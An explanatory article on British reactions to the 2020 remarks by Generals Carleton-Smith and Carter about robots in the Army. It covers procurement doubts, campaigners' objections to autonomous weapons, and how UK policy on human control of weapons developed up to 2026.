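# Reactions to General Sir Mark Carleton-Smith's 2020 remarks on robots in the British Army

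## What Carleton-Smith said in 2020, and what Carter said

On 29 September 2020 General Sir Mark Carleton-Smith, the professional head of the British Army, said the Army aimed to have soldiers and robots commonly working together by 2025. On 8 November his superior, General Sir Nick Carter, said in a television interview that a future army of 120,000 might include 30,000 robots. Critics replied that the Army could not build or field such machines, that machines might kill without a human deciding to, and that robots would become an excuse for cutting troops. Most were answering Carter, though some later accounts are unclear about which general said what.

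Carleton-Smith was Chief of the General Staff (CGS), the head of the Army, from June 2018 to June 2022. Carter was Chief of the Defence Staff (CDS), the head of all the UK armed forces, from June 2018 to November 2021. He had been CGS immediately before Carleton-Smith, which may be why some writers later gave Carter the wrong title.

### The September briefing

Carleton-Smith spoke at Denison Barracks in Hermitage, Berkshire, while visiting 77th Brigade, an Army formation that specialises in online and information operations. His speech, published in full in Joint Forces News' *Asymmetric Army* (2020), set out a general vision of an "Asymmetric Army for the digital age" and included two short paragraphs and a slogan about robots. By an asymmetric army he meant one that exploits an opponent's weaknesses and counters its strengths. He wanted more special operations and intelligence work, more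 troops stationed abroad, and training against a mock enemy that fights in every domain.

The slogan "boots and bots" meant soldiers and robots in the same force. It appeared next to "proxies and pixels" in a sentence about integrating old and new ways of fighting.

The date appeared in the first of the two paragraphs: "We aim for Human-Machine teaming to become commonplace by 2025". Human-machine teaming means soldiers and robotic or autonomous systems working together on a task. The British Army (2022) later explained that machines would take the "dull, dirty and dangerous" jobs, while soldiers would keep the parts of a mission that need human judgement. A government release from Carleton-Smith's time as CGS, *British Army outlines battlefield of tomorrow*, gives examples: uncrewed vehicles that scout ahead or carry aid to remote regions, equipment against enemy drones, sensors, and "effectors",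 a military term that covers weapons. The equipment on show at the barracks was more modest. Soldiers of the Specialised Infantry Group, who work in small teams with partner forces in countries such as Iraq and Somalia, talked about the tiny Black Hornet drone, some larger drones, and robots that bring up supplies.

Carleton-Smith said the Army was developing this teaming through the Army Warfighting Experiment, its series of trials with new equipment. He announced on 29 September that "the first robotic vehicles" would reach 2 PARA (the 2nd Battalion of the Parachute Regiment) and the School of Infantry "this month", but did not name the vehicles. Forces News' *Britain's Future Robotic Army* points out that bomb-disposal units had worked with robots for decades, so he presumably meant the first of their kind for infantry soldiers.

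He went much further in the next paragraph, without giving a date. "In time", he said, armoured fighting vehicles would become command hubs, or "motherships", each commanding a team of robots and so producing "a new form of combat mass". In military usage, mass means the quantity of fighting power. If an armoured vehicle's crew could direct several uncrewed machines as well as their own vehicle, a unit could field more sensors and guns without more soldiers. Artillery with a longer range than any the Army had used before would stand behind the motherships, "firing on targets identified by swarms of drones". A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate their movements.

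The 2025 aim therefore applied to teaming, not to the motherships or the swarms. A critic who faults Carleton-Smith because no British armoured vehicle commanded a robot team by 2025 is holding him to a promise he did not make.

The press stayed close to his text. Forces News' *Army Promised 'Unrelenting Transformation' In Vision For Future* and Army Technology, a trade publication, both quote the motherships, the swarms and the vehicles for 2 PARA. Neither gives a number of robots, because Carleton-Smith gave none. He also did not say how many units would need to work with robots for teaming to count as commonplace, what it would cost, or which robots, if any, would carry weapons.

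He also did not say who would decide to fire. His sentence about the artillery comes closest, but it describes only drones identifying a target and guns shooting at it, with no mention of a decision in between.

He was just as careful about the size of the Army. He said "This Army will need people" and declined to prejudge the government's defence review. But he admitted that the existing system for getting new technology to the troops was "simply not good enough for the digital age", which bears on the 2025 date.

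In a comment beneath the speech, the editor of Joint Forces News complained that the Ministry of Defence (MoD) had not invited the specialist defence press. He suspected that it preferred stories it had produced itself. The questions he wanted to ask were about the soldiers' uniforms, rifles and trucks, not robots.

### The November interview

Carter made his remark on Remembrance Sunday, the annual commemoration of the war dead, on Sky News' *Sophy Ridge on Sunday*. Forces News' *Coronavirus Pandemic Has Made World War Three 'A Risk'* covered the same appearance but led with his warning that regional conflicts could escalate and did not mention the robots.

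Matthew Taylor's *Sunday shows round-up* for *The Spectator* identifies the interviewer as Sky's Deborah Haynes. TweakTown's *UK armed forces boss*, a short item on a technology and gaming site, quotes Carter's answer at greater length and shows that he qualified the figure before giving it. He began by saying that the country would see armed forces "designed for the 2030s", which would not arrive overnight. He said he could not spell this out, "not least because decisions haven't been taken", but was hinting at a different way of measuring effects. He then said he suspected that the Army could one day number 120,000, of which 30,000 "might be robots", and ended the sentence with "who knows?" He added that people should open their minds to the effect an army can achieve and stop letting numbers settle the matter.

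The most quoted number in the affair comes from an answer in which Carter argued that numbers matter less than people think. He gave it as an illustration and hedged it before and after. Engadget's *UK general says a quarter of the army could be robots* reported at the time that he was careful not to set firm targets. The figure was not a slip of the tongue, though, because he had given a similar breakdown in March 2020 for a 120,000-strong force of regulars, reservists, civilians and robots.

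Later that morning he told the BBC's *Andrew Marr Show* that there would be robots on the battlefield and that "there already are today". He said this might change the "manpower mix". Asked whether the government's review would recommend a smaller army, he said no decisions had been made.

"Robot soldiers" was a press phrase. It appears in quotation marks in the headline and opening line of The Independent's *Thousands of ‘robot soldiers’ could be fighting in British army*, but not in any of the newspaper's quotes from Carter. He spoke of "robots" and of "autonomous platforms and robotics". The press phrase suggests an armed machine that replaces an infantryman, while Carter's words would also cover a supply cart, a surveillance drone or a mine-clearing vehicle. TweakTown went further than The Independent and wrote of Terminators.

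### A delayed review and a one-year budget

Both generals spoke while the government was deciding how much money the forces would get and what they should look like. It was making those decisions through the Integrated Review, a review of security, defence and foreign policy that Downing Street described as the largest of its kind since the end of the Cold War. The pandemic had already delayed it. In the autumn Rishi Sunak, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, replaced the multi-year spending review on which the defence plans depended with a one-year budget. Military chiefs had expected a three-year plan, according to The Independent.

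The Defense Post's *Quarter of British Soldiers Could Be Robots By 2030s, Top General Says* quotes Carter as saying that the forces would argue for a multi-year settlement because "we need long-term investment". Talks with Downing Street and the Treasury were still going on. The Stop the War Coalition's *Never Again* treated the whole interview as part of a campaign for military money, and objected to his making the case on Remembrance Sunday.

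That reading is reasonable but limited. A general bargaining for several years of funding has reason to describe an attractive future that only such funding can buy, and the 30,000 robots fit that purpose well. Carter may still have believed the figure, but it was not an approved plan, because the decisions that could have approved it had not yet been made.

Later in November the Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, announced an extra £16.5 billion for defence over four years. Forces News' *Military Chief* reports that Carter, in response, again said that decisions about personnel numbers had yet to be made. In March 2021 the government published the Integrated Review, together with a Defence Command Paper that set out what the review meant for the forces. The headline of ITV News' report, *Army to be cut by nearly 10,000 troops* (2021), focused on the paper's troop cuts.

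### Remote control, autonomy and the loop

Neither general said how much his robots would do for themselves, and a good part of the later argument turns on it.

A person operates a remotely controlled machine by watching through its cameras and sending it each command by radio. An autonomous machine uses its own software to choose how to act within a task someone has given it. Many real systems combine the two. Forces News describes trials of Titan, a supply vehicle from QinetiQ and Milrem Robotics, in which an operator at a control station gave the vehicle a task and it then found its own way across mixed terrain. Titan drove autonomously, but the question of autonomous firing did not arise because it carried supplies. A machine can also be steered by hand but carry a weapon that picks its own targets.

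Asking which functions a machine performs by itself is therefore more useful than asking whether it is "autonomous". In the sense that most concerns the critics, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a further human decision once someone has activated it. Governments and campaigners also dispute the exact definition of the term.

Carter's phrase "autonomous platforms" does not specify which functions he meant. The Independent's "autonomous or remotely controlled machines" was the newspaper's paraphrase. Engadget guessed that truly automatic robots in the British Army might be limited to unarmed types such as cargo trucks and scouts. It also noted that remotely controlled drones need operators and might require more people in the long run, so the number of robots alone does not show how many soldiers an army could do without.

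For attacks in particular, writers on the subject describe the human role by its position relative to a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. Carleton-Smith's artillery makes a convenient example:

| Position of the human | What it means | With drones that find targets for guns |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | A person must approve each attack | The drones send a location, an officer approves it, and the gun fires |
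| On the loop | A person can stop an attack | The gun fires unless an officer cancels in time |
| Out of the loop | A person has no part in the attack once the system is active | The drones pass the location straight to the gun, which fires |

All three arrangements fit what Carleton-Smith said. The middle one is the hardest to judge from outside, because an officer with two seconds and a blurred picture can hardly use a power to cancel. Ken Payne, of the Defence Studies Department at King's College London, describes a fourth, "before the loop", in which people set the goals in advance and the machines do the rest.

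### How the remarks ran together

The two generals had overlapping jobs, and both talked about robots in the same autumn, while the same review was pending. Reporters presented their statements together and began to get details wrong.

The Defense Post wrote that Carter's comment came "a week after" Carleton-Smith's, but the interval was nearly six weeks. Carleton-Smith could have repeated himself around 1 November, but no report of this has surfaced, and the wording suggests that The Defense Post was describing his September remarks. It said he wanted "teams of humans and machines to be commonplace by 2025", and the same phrase appears in Now My News' *Robot Wars* (2020), an unsigned repost of a press report on the September briefing. "A week" is almost certainly a mistake, and it made the two remarks look like parts of one announcement.

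*British Armed Forces Could be Recruiting Robots by the 2030s*, by David Paul, covers Carter's interview and adds a statement from Carleton-Smith praising robotic systems. Paul correctly dates the statement to 2019, when the MoD put £66 million into speeding up robotics projects, but a hurried reader could easily mistake it for Carleton-Smith's endorsement of Carter's figure of 30,000 robots.

Forces News, in *Britain's Future Robotic Army*, misdated Carter's remark to Remembrance Day 2019 and called him "Chief of General Staff", which was Carleton-Smith's post. Anyone who looked up who held that post in 2019 would have found Carleton-Smith instead of Carter.

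Payne's article correctly attributes the speculation about 30,000 robots to Carter, the Chief of the Defence Staff. Below the article is a trackback, an automatic notice that another website has linked to it. The extract in the notice contains a question about how one would lead the "CGS's planned robotic 30,000 strong army". This wrongly attributes the idea to Carleton-Smith, presents speculation as a plan, and treats the robots as the whole army rather than a quarter of it.

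Even writers who named the right general sometimes made his remarks sound firmer than they were. Thin Pinstriped Line's *Regimental Robot Duty* (2020), a post on a British defence blog, opens by saying that the Chief of the Defence Staff had "announced" a large increase in robots by 2030. Its questions about maintenance, training and trust are good ones whatever Carter meant, but its complaint about a "fairly punchy timeline" is weaker because Carter had said "who knows?"

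Each reaction has to be weighed against the remark it answered. Drone Wars UK's *UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots writes to Defence Secretary* (2020) reproduces a letter that member groups of the campaign sent that November. The groups quoted Carter's words from Sky and asked whether he had signalled a change of policy. They did not mention Carleton-Smith, so their letter is evidence of how people received Carter's remarks. Similarly, doubts about the 30,000 figure do not apply to the 2025 aim, and a missed deadline in 2025 would not disprove a guess about the 2030s.

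## Doubts that the Army could build and field the robots

The defence journalist Francis Tusa, editor of *Defence Analysis*, raised an early doubt in evidence to MPs on 6 October 2020, a week after Carleton-Smith's briefing and a month before Carter spoke of 30,000 robots. The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Progress in delivering the British Army's armoured vehicle capability* (2020) records that comments by the CDS and the CGS had prompted him to look back at an old vehicle programme, the Future Rapid Effect System (FRES). He found the new language "very close to identical" to the old. He said the concept was "fundamentally flawed when it was FRES" and that he saw no difference now.

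The new language came from the Integrated Operating Concept, a Ministry of Defence paper of 30 September on how the forces would fight in future. *Obsolescent and outgunned* (2021), the House of Commons Defence Committee's report following the hearings, reproduces the concept's main features. The ministry wanted smaller and faster equipment, less armour in exchange for more mobility, and a mix of crewed, uncrewed and autonomous machines.

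Tusa was arguing from precedent in that answer, which did not mention robots. He said the Army had made a similar promise before and the vehicles had never arrived.

### What happened to FRES

The Army wanted FRES to replace three ageing fleets of armoured vehicles, some dating from the 1960s. It planned more than 3,000 new vehicles in heavy, utility and reconnaissance families, to fill 16 battlefield roles. They were to be lighter than tanks so the Army could send them abroad quickly. Tusa put the start of the programme in the late 1990s, while the committee dates its concept phase from 2001. The date for the first version slipped to 2012 and then to 2015. The ministry cancelled the programme in 2008 after spending £133 million, and an earlier Defence Committee called it a fiasco.

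Britain had already abandoned two related projects. It spent £131 million on a reconnaissance vehicle called TRACER before giving it up in 2001. In the mid-1990s it also joined Germany and France in a project to build an eight-wheeled troop carrier. It left in 2003 after spending £57 million, mainly because the vehicle was too heavy for a Hercules transport aircraft. In 2019 the ministry signed a £2.8 billion contract for more than 500 of the same vehicle, by then called Boxer.

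Tusa blamed a habit of rejecting the previous team's plans and asking for something better. In the 1990s, teams asked for electric armour and "high-tech digital vehicles". He told the House of Commons Defence Committee that many of those ideas were not technically feasible then and still were not in 2020.

His comparison fits the "motherships", which depended on the kind of large vehicle programme that had failed, better than it fits small drones or supply robots. The Army can buy a few drones or supply robots, try them with one unit and send them back if they are useless, without first agreeing on a family of 3,000 vehicles.

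### What the manufacturers and the Army told MPs

The other expert at the hearing, Nicholas Drummond, who advised the German tank maker Krauss-Maffei Wegmann, thought Tusa was too harsh. He said that an armoured vehicle normally takes ten years to bring into service, and that the safety case for a new gun alone can take three. He meant this as a defence of the ministry, but by his estimate an armoured vehicle that the Army began to design in 2020 would arrive around 2030, too late for a five-year target. Earlier in the session, Tusa had cited a much faster programme, France's Scorpion, which went from decision to delivery in just over four years.

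Three manufacturers spoke after them. Asked about new technology, Lee Fellows of Lockheed Martin UK said that unmanned capability was "nearly, not quite, there". Carew Wilks of General Dynamics, which makes the Ajax reconnaissance vehicle, was more enthusiastic. His company had recently taken part in Army experiments in which the crew of one armoured vehicle managed several uncrewed air or ground vehicles from inside it. Wilks used the word "mothership". He had a vehicle to sell, but his evidence shows that the Army had at least tried what Carleton-Smith was describing.

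Lieutenant General Christopher Tickell, Carleton-Smith's deputy, answered for the Army before the House of Commons Defence Committee on 20 October. He did not address the comparison with FRES. When Gavin Robinson, a member of the committee, suggested that the Army was in "managed decline", Tickell pointed to an experiment on Salisbury Plain the day before. It was the third in about 18 months, and the aim was to introduce autonomy, machine learning and artificial intelligence.

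Tickell also said that the Army would add technology in increments as it became available, so two infantry battalions might never look quite the same. This is a sensible way to avoid another FRES, because a failed purchase for one battalion costs far less than a failed fleet. But it makes it hard to say when the Army has met Carleton-Smith's aim of making work with robots commonplace, because robots can be routine in one battalion and almost unknown in the next.

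At the same session Chris Bushell, the official in charge of buying land equipment, attributed Ajax's delay to technical problems, quality problems and "optimism bias". The date for its initial operating capability, the point at which a first unit can use a new system, had moved from July 2020 to June 2021.

### The vehicles that were to command the robots

A crew that directs several robots needs a vehicle that can receive and display video and position data from each machine, send back orders and share the information with other units. Older vehicles cannot easily do this. Tickell told the committee that the FV430, a troop carrier from the 1960s that the Army still used, would never link fully into the Army's new digital network. Jeremy Quin, the minister for defence procurement, described Ajax as the first fully digital vehicle to enter service with the Army.

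The ministry made the same connection in its written evidence, stating that upgraded and networked armoured vehicles would, "in the longer term", be a critical link to an autonomous future through human-machine teaming. The most ambitious part of the robot plan therefore depended on the Army getting its ordinary vehicles first.

In March 2021 the House of Commons Defence Committee called the recent history of those vehicles "deplorable". It found that between 1997 and late 2020 the ministry had not brought any new armoured vehicles into service from its core programme, apart from a small number of engineering vehicles and Viking carriers. The ministry had spent at least £321 million on programmes it later cancelled. Tusa's figure was much higher, about £5.6 billion since 2000, but he appears to have counted all spending on armoured vehicles, including projects that were still running.

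The committee expected new vehicles only to "trickle into service" over the next four years, too few to make a material difference by 2025. It also feared that the £3.2 billion programme for the communications network would be late and might be obsolete on arrival.

The government replied in May 2021, after its defence review, and the House of Commons Defence Committee published the reply. The government's plans for the four main vehicles show that the motherships were a long way off.

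| Vehicle | Position in March 2021 | Government's plan in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Ajax (reconnaissance) | First deliveries, due in 2017, began in July 2020 with a version that has no turret | Continue, with technical problems still to solve |
| Warrior (carries infantry into battle) | Over £400 million spent on an upgrade, with no production contract | Cancel the upgrade and retire the vehicle |
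| Challenger 2 (tank) | No decision on an upgrade | Upgrade 148 to Challenger 3, with initial capability in November 2027 and full capability in November 2030 |
| Boxer (carries infantry) | More than 500 on order, with deliveries from 2023 at about one a week | Speed up deliveries and reach full capability by 2030 |

The government conceded that the "broad and demanding" requirement behind FRES "could not easily be met", but disputed that it had delivered nothing. It listed 408 Challenger 2 tanks, 401 Foxhound patrol vehicles and 60 Terrier engineering vehicles, among others, and pointed out that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had taken up money, specialists and attention. This is a fair defence of the ministry's general record, but it does little to answer doubts about the motherships, because by Quin's account none of these earlier vehicles was fully digital.

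The committee also worried that the Army might give up its existing armour in return for advanced technology that turned out not to be ready. It called this "jam tomorrow", a British expression for a benefit that is repeatedly promised but never provided. The committee wanted small steps and experiments instead of one large change. The government replied that it now had "far greater confidence" that its programme used mature technology, and promised to consider new technology only when it was mature enough.

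If the Army keeps that promise and waits for technology to mature, it will avoid some expensive failures but field robots later than an army that takes the risk.

### Payne's near future and distant future

Payne's article of December 2020 took Carter's 30,000 robots as its starting point and focused more on what the machines could do than on procurement. He thought they were not good enough yet. He wrote that the most advanced AI of the day was "closer to an abacus than it is Arnie" and that combat would remain distinctively human for a long time.

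Payne then asked what might change as the machines improved. An air force has to train each pilot, but it can copy software as often as it likes, which makes it possible to overwhelm a defence with large numbers of disposable machines. AI is also good at finding patterns in huge amounts of data, so troops will find it harder to hide, and it is fast, perhaps too fast for a human commander to keep up. He qualified most of these points, noting that swarms need fuel and that an enemy can deceive some AI systems with altered images or false signals.

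He predicted that the first ground robots would join human platoons and squads, because they were still clunky and "only infantry can hold ground", which is close to what Carleton-Smith had in mind for 2025. He expected machines to "come to dominate tactical action" later, first in the air and under the sea and eventually on land.

At that stage Payne also expected machines to take over some command. He borrowed "mosaic warfare" from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In this approach, a tactical commander assembles forces from the reserve to suit each moment of a battle. In Payne's version that commander is a machine, because asking a human for reinforcements would take too long. Officers at brigade and division headquarters would spend more time keeping the reserve supplied and running, and fewer would have the chance to win a battle by a brilliant decision.

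Payne called this vision speculative and "far distant". A reader commented that Archidamus of Sparta saw the new arrow-throwing catapults in about 335 BC and concluded that courage was a thing of the past. The reader wondered whether the professor was making the same mistake.

The first half of Payne's article deserves more confidence than the second. Payne based it on the visible limits of existing machines, and it gives a good reason to doubt that a quarter of an army could soon consist of robots. The second half gives no date, so nothing that happened by 2026 could refute it, but it does show that someone could think Carter's figure premature but not absurd.

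Bobby Hellard, a technology journalist, thought the idea was out of date. In IT Pro's *It's too late to let slip the robodogs of war*, he asked why a general would want killing machines when one bad email attachment can shut down an organisation. He believed that Boston Dynamics, the best-known maker of walking robots, had never produced anything useful in battle, and that a tight budget would be better spent on tools for cyber warfare. His doubt about walking robots was reasonable, but Carter had not asked for them. Cyber tools also compete with robots for money but cannot do the same jobs, such as carrying ammunition to a platoon or looking over a hill.

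### The Army lowers the bar for 2025

In January 2022 the British Army set out a more detailed plan for robotic and autonomous systems. It wanted "viable" capabilities in its light brigade combat team by 2025, but expected to integrate them widely across the division, a formation of several brigades, only by 2035.

This is a narrower promise than Carleton-Smith's, because a capability can be viable in one brigade while most soldiers have never worked with a robot. The planners did not say they were giving up his aim, and they hoped to speed up the programme where possible, but their dates imply that robots would become normal across the main fighting force about ten years after 2025.

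They also divided the development of human-machine teams into stages:

- In an enhanced team, soldiers control the machines as tools. This takes a lot of their attention, and the unit keeps its existing structure.
- In an integrated team, soldiers give the machines tasks, and the Army designs the unit around both.
- In a supervised team, the machines outperform people at the task and need only supervision.

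The stages help to explain why buying robots is not enough. At the first stage a robot may give a platoon more work, because somebody has to drive it, charge it and watch its screen. The planners cited the tank as a warning. Britain introduced tanks in 1916 to support infantry in the existing way of fighting, and they did not win the war. German commanders gained far more from tanks in 1939, when they built a new way of fighting around them.

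In October 2023 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, published *Uncrewed Ground Systems*, a study of uncrewed ground vehicles. Many armies were running trials of these vehicles, which could potentially carry cargo, evacuate casualties, scout, detect chemical agents, relay communications and support troops with fire. But the study reported a "significant" gap between these ideal uses and what the machines could then do.

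RUSI also found that planners had often neglected some basic questions: how the vehicles would reach the place where soldiers needed them, what they could realistically do there, and how soldiers would get on with them. For example, a robot that carries a platoon's supplies for the last kilometre still needs a truck to bring it that far, and a soldier who has to rescue it from a ditch is in more danger than before. RUSI also considered Carter's figures of 90,000 soldiers and 30,000 robots, and judged that reaching them from the forces of 2023 would take "a significant jump".

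### What recent wars support

Evidence from combat gives the generals more support, although the strongest of it concerns aerial drones. Carleton-Smith had described long-range guns firing at targets that drones had found. The House of Commons Defence Committee noted that Russian forces in Ukraine had been doing something similar since 2014, using surveillance drones to spot targets that artillery could strike within minutes. The British version was to use coordinated swarms, which is harder, but the basic method was already in use.

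A second example was the war in Nagorno-Karabakh, which was under way when the generals spoke. Azerbaijan fought Armenian forces there from September to November 2020. The British Army later concluded that the Azerbaijanis had used sensors to direct long-range fire and had beaten better-trained troops in prepared positions. It warned that British forces facing such an enemy would find much of their equipment outmatched.

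Neither case shows that ground robots work, because a drone flies over the mud, rubble and ditches that stop a small vehicle, and it usually has a clearer radio link to its operator. Jack Watling, a land warfare specialist at RUSI, told Forces News that drones would not replace soldiers on the battlefield, but that soldiers who did not know how to use them, or how to respond to an enemy who did, "will be beaten". His view supports Carleton-Smith's case for teaming soldiers with robots more than Carter's illustration of robots making up a quarter of the force.

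### Did teaming become commonplace by 2025?

Carleton-Smith did not say what would count as a robot, so whether the Army could build and field them depends on the definition used. Soldiers already used bomb-disposal robots and small drones when he spoke, so he must have meant more than those.

The Army held several robot trials before 2020 and more afterwards. Colonel Jim Howard, who commands its Experimentation and Trials Group, earlier oversaw Project Streetfighter 2, in which soldiers explored ideas for improving the tank. According to Defence iQ, a conference organiser, one idea was to pair tanks with uncrewed ground vehicles under the name Armoured Wolfpack. This concept is very close to the mothership idea, but exploring a concept does not put it into service.

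The large orders were for crewed vehicles, 589 Ajax and 508 Boxers. These might one day be used to command robots, but the Army needed them anyway for other reasons.

"Commonplace" means in routine use, and the case that the Army achieved this is weak. Its own plan for 2025 covered only one light brigade. Defence iQ's undated introduction to an interview with Howard, *From Experimentation to the Front Line*, describes uncrewed systems as still moving "towards operational reality", with connecting machines, people and data now the main difficulty. The Army as a whole therefore probably missed Carleton-Smith's aim, even if some units came to work with drones and robots every day.

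Tusa's doubt held up best on large armoured vehicles, where he had the most evidence. Under the government's own timetable, neither the Challenger 3 nor the Boxer fleet would be fully ready before 2030. The motherships had no deadline, but they depended on a procurement system that had missed many deadlines.

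## Objections to machines that could kill without a human decision

Campaigners against autonomous weapons were more concerned with what the Army would let its robots do than with whether it could build them. On 20 November 2020, twelve days after Carter's interview, the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote to Ben Wallace, the Defence Secretary, to ask whether the government had changed its policy.

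Eleven people signed the letter. Ten signed for organisations that included Amnesty International UK, the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, the Campaign Against Arms Trade and Saferworld, and the eleventh was the campaign's coordinator, Maiara Folly. Amnesty's student representatives at six universities added their names.

### What the campaigners wanted to know

The campaigners' letter is mainly about the next round of UN talks on autonomous weapons and discusses Carter in one paragraph near the end. Governments hold these talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers.

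Britain had submitted a working paper to the talks on the human role in autonomous warfare. The campaigners agreed with its two main reasons for keeping people in control: somebody must be responsible for the use of force, and human dignity requires human control. They disagreed about when people should exercise that control. They thought the government put too much weight on the early stages of design and testing, and too little on "actual, specific battlefield decisions".

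The campaigners said that meaningful human control required limits on a weapon's targets and on where and for how long it operates. For example, an officer might send a drone to attack tanks inside a two-kilometre square during the next ten minutes. The drone would select the tank, but the officer would have decided almost everything else and could check the square for civilians first. Without the boundary and time limit, the officer could check very little.

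The campaigners asked what examples or experiences supported the government's argument that automating some targeting tasks could bring "humanitarian benefits". They also asked for case studies of how British forces controlled the sensor-based weapons they already had. They did not accept that existing law was "more than sufficient", and they wanted a new treaty.

### Did Carter contradict the policy?

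The campaigners quoted Carter as saying that Britain would "absolutely avail ourselves of autonomous platforms and robotics wherever we can", followed by his remark about 30,000 robots. They wrote that these remarks "appear to be in conflict" with official policy.

The letter exists in two versions that quote UK policy on autonomous weapons differently. In the web version, published in Article 36's *Letter to the UK government* (2020) and on Drone Wars UK's site, the Ministry of Defence "has no intention to develop systems that operate without human intervention" in a weapon's chain of command. In the PDF, the UK "has no intention of developing fully autonomous weapon systems". Both versions cite the same military publication on unmanned aircraft. The web version's wording is stricter because it does not depend on what the government means by "fully".

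Carter's words did not break either promise, because an autonomous platform does not have to be armed. The Guardian's report of the interview, which Low (2020) reposted on a blog, also included the ministry's position that only humans could fire weapons. The campaigners placed the 30,000 robots "in the near future", although Carter had been talking about the 2030s.

The campaigners still had good reason to ask how far Carter's comments reflected a change of policy. He said "wherever we can" and made no exception for weapons, and neither he nor Carleton-Smith was reported as saying what jobs the robots would do. A person can also fire a weapon that then finds its own target, so the ministry's assurance about who fires did not guarantee that a person would choose the target. Both the campaigners' question and their phrase "apparent conflict" were cautious enough to fit this evidence.

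The letter did not name Carleton-Smith, and neither Article 36 nor Drone Wars UK mentioned his September briefing when introducing it. Yet the artillery guided by drone swarms that he described was arguably closer to the letter's subject than the number Carter gave.

The government replied on 4 January 2021 through the Counter Proliferation and Arms Control Centre, a joint unit of the defence and foreign ministries. Article 36 was encouraged that officials again said human control should be the focus of the international talks. It was disappointed that they did not directly explain the benefits they expected from the technology, beyond saying generally that it could support compliance with the laws of war. Article 36's summary of the reply does not mention any answer about Carter.

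### Easier wars and unclear blame

The British opinion website UnHerd published an essay on Carter's remark the same month. It opens with an imagined attack in which a missile hits a house at night, villagers come to help, and a swarm of insect-sized drones blows them up one by one without any human control.

The essayist could see why generals wanted such machines, which react faster than people, fit into smaller spaces, and need no food or sleep. They also spare a government the deaths of its own soldiers. This was the essayist's first worry, because a leader considering an attack weighs the likely gain against the risk of dead or captured troops. If robots remove most of that risk, the leader will probably attack more often. The essayist thought drones had already had this effect over the previous two decades, and cited scholars who argue that strikes along the Afghan-Pakistani border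 created suicide bombers instead of eliminating them.

This is a serious argument, but it applies equally to remotely controlled robots. A pilot on the ground controlled the drones in those strikes, and a person decided to fire, so requiring a human decision would not answer the objection.

The second worry does concern autonomy. The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid disproportionate harm, and a court judging an attack will ask what the people responsible knew and intended. Armies prepare for this by making one person answerable. Before dropping a bomb close to friendly troops, for example, a pilot asks for the initials of the commander on the ground, who accepts the risk by giving them. The essayist asked whether we should blame the commander, the programmer or the robot if an autonomous weapon kills innocent villagers.

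A commander who releases a weapon still chooses the time and place, and a court can ask whether that choice was reckless, so the essayist went too far in thinking it obvious that nobody could take responsibility in the same way. Responsibility is harder to assign when the commander and the programmer both acted reasonably and the machine made a mistake that neither could have foreseen. The campaign's limits on targets, place and time would make such cases rarer because the commander would have fewer situations to foresee.

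The essay ends with the prediction that an enemy attacking with fully autonomous weapons would quickly overwhelm weapons that had to wait for a human decision, and that in a fight for survival, the British and American commitment to human oversight "might crumble rather rapidly".

Other critics objected to preparing for war at all. Glenton (2020) complained in *Britain's top general reminds us what Remembrance is really about*, an article in the left-wing outlet The Canary, that the press had attacked climate protesters at the Cenotaph but had hardly criticised a general for "lobbying for money and robot soldiers" on Remembrance Sunday.

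### The policy of 2022

In June 2022 the government published a policy on military AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, which did not rule out AI in weapons. The Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reports that the government wrote that there must be "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets.

The phrase sensibly allows human involvement to vary with the situation. A ship's crew may have only seconds to shoot down an incoming missile over empty sea, while an officer planning a strike on a building in a town may have hours. Requiring the same human step in both cases could sink the ship without protecting anyone. But an outsider cannot tell from the phrase how much involvement a given context requires, or who decides.

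The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, quotes the 2022 paper as promising "meaningful human control" through context-appropriate involvement. The government had thus adopted the campaigners' term, but the quoted phrase did not include their limits on targets, place and time. The table shows how the official wording developed.

| Date | Document | Human role |
|---|---|---|
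| Quoted in November 2020 | Military publication on unmanned aircraft | No systems "without human intervention" in the chain of command over a weapon |
| June 2022 | *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* | "Context-appropriate human involvement" |
| 2024 | British submission to the UN | No "fully autonomous weapon systems" |
| November 2024 | Joint Service Publication 936, the ministry's rules on AI | "Appropriate human oversight" |

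In its 2024 submission, which sounds like the firmest of these, the government added that no state should develop or deploy such weapons. It defined them as weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement, or outside human responsibility and accountability. So Britain was promising not to build weapons with less human involvement than it considered appropriate. A missile that chooses its own target could be allowed under this definition if officials judged that setting its search area was enough human involvement.

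Britain already had a missile of roughly this kind. Justin Bronk, an air power specialist quoted in RUSI's *Ukraine drone warfare reignites the race for killer robots*, describes the first version of Brimstone as a weapon that can find and destroy vehicles within an area its operators have assigned. It would probably count as the kind of autonomous weapon that most concerns the critics. Under its own definition, though, the government can say that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons.

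Watts told a parliamentary inquiry in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* that there was no universally agreed definition of autonomous weapons and that this was unlikely to change. He thought the parties chose definitions that suited their interests. A broad definition would matter to Britain because it would put an existing weapon, Brimstone, under any new rules.

### Taking the human out "when required"

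In late May 2026 Al Carns, the armed forces minister, spoke to the Financial Times after a drone industry meeting in Riga. He said there must be a human in the loop, but that Britain must be able "to take the human out of the loop when required", because its adversaries would not care about having one. The newspaper reported that some officials wanted human involvement to become optional.

This is very close to the reasoning the UnHerd essayist had expected in 2020, except that Carns offered it in advance rather than in the middle of a losing battle. A senior British military official had made a similar point in a lecture the previous December, saying that machines were "already hunting humans on the battlefield in Ukraine".

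Carns insisted that he was describing existing policy. He pointed out that some British missiles could already fly forward, identify targets and strike them. "We have strict rules and regulations," he said, and promised to stick to them.

Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) described officials as considering whether to lift a requirement that humans always choose targets, but the 2022 policy had never stated such a requirement. Jessica Dorsey, a specialist in international law at Utrecht University, told the Financial Times that no specific British commitment explicitly forbids taking humans out of targeting decisions, though doing so could put "significant pressure" on the law governing responsibility and the protection of civilians.

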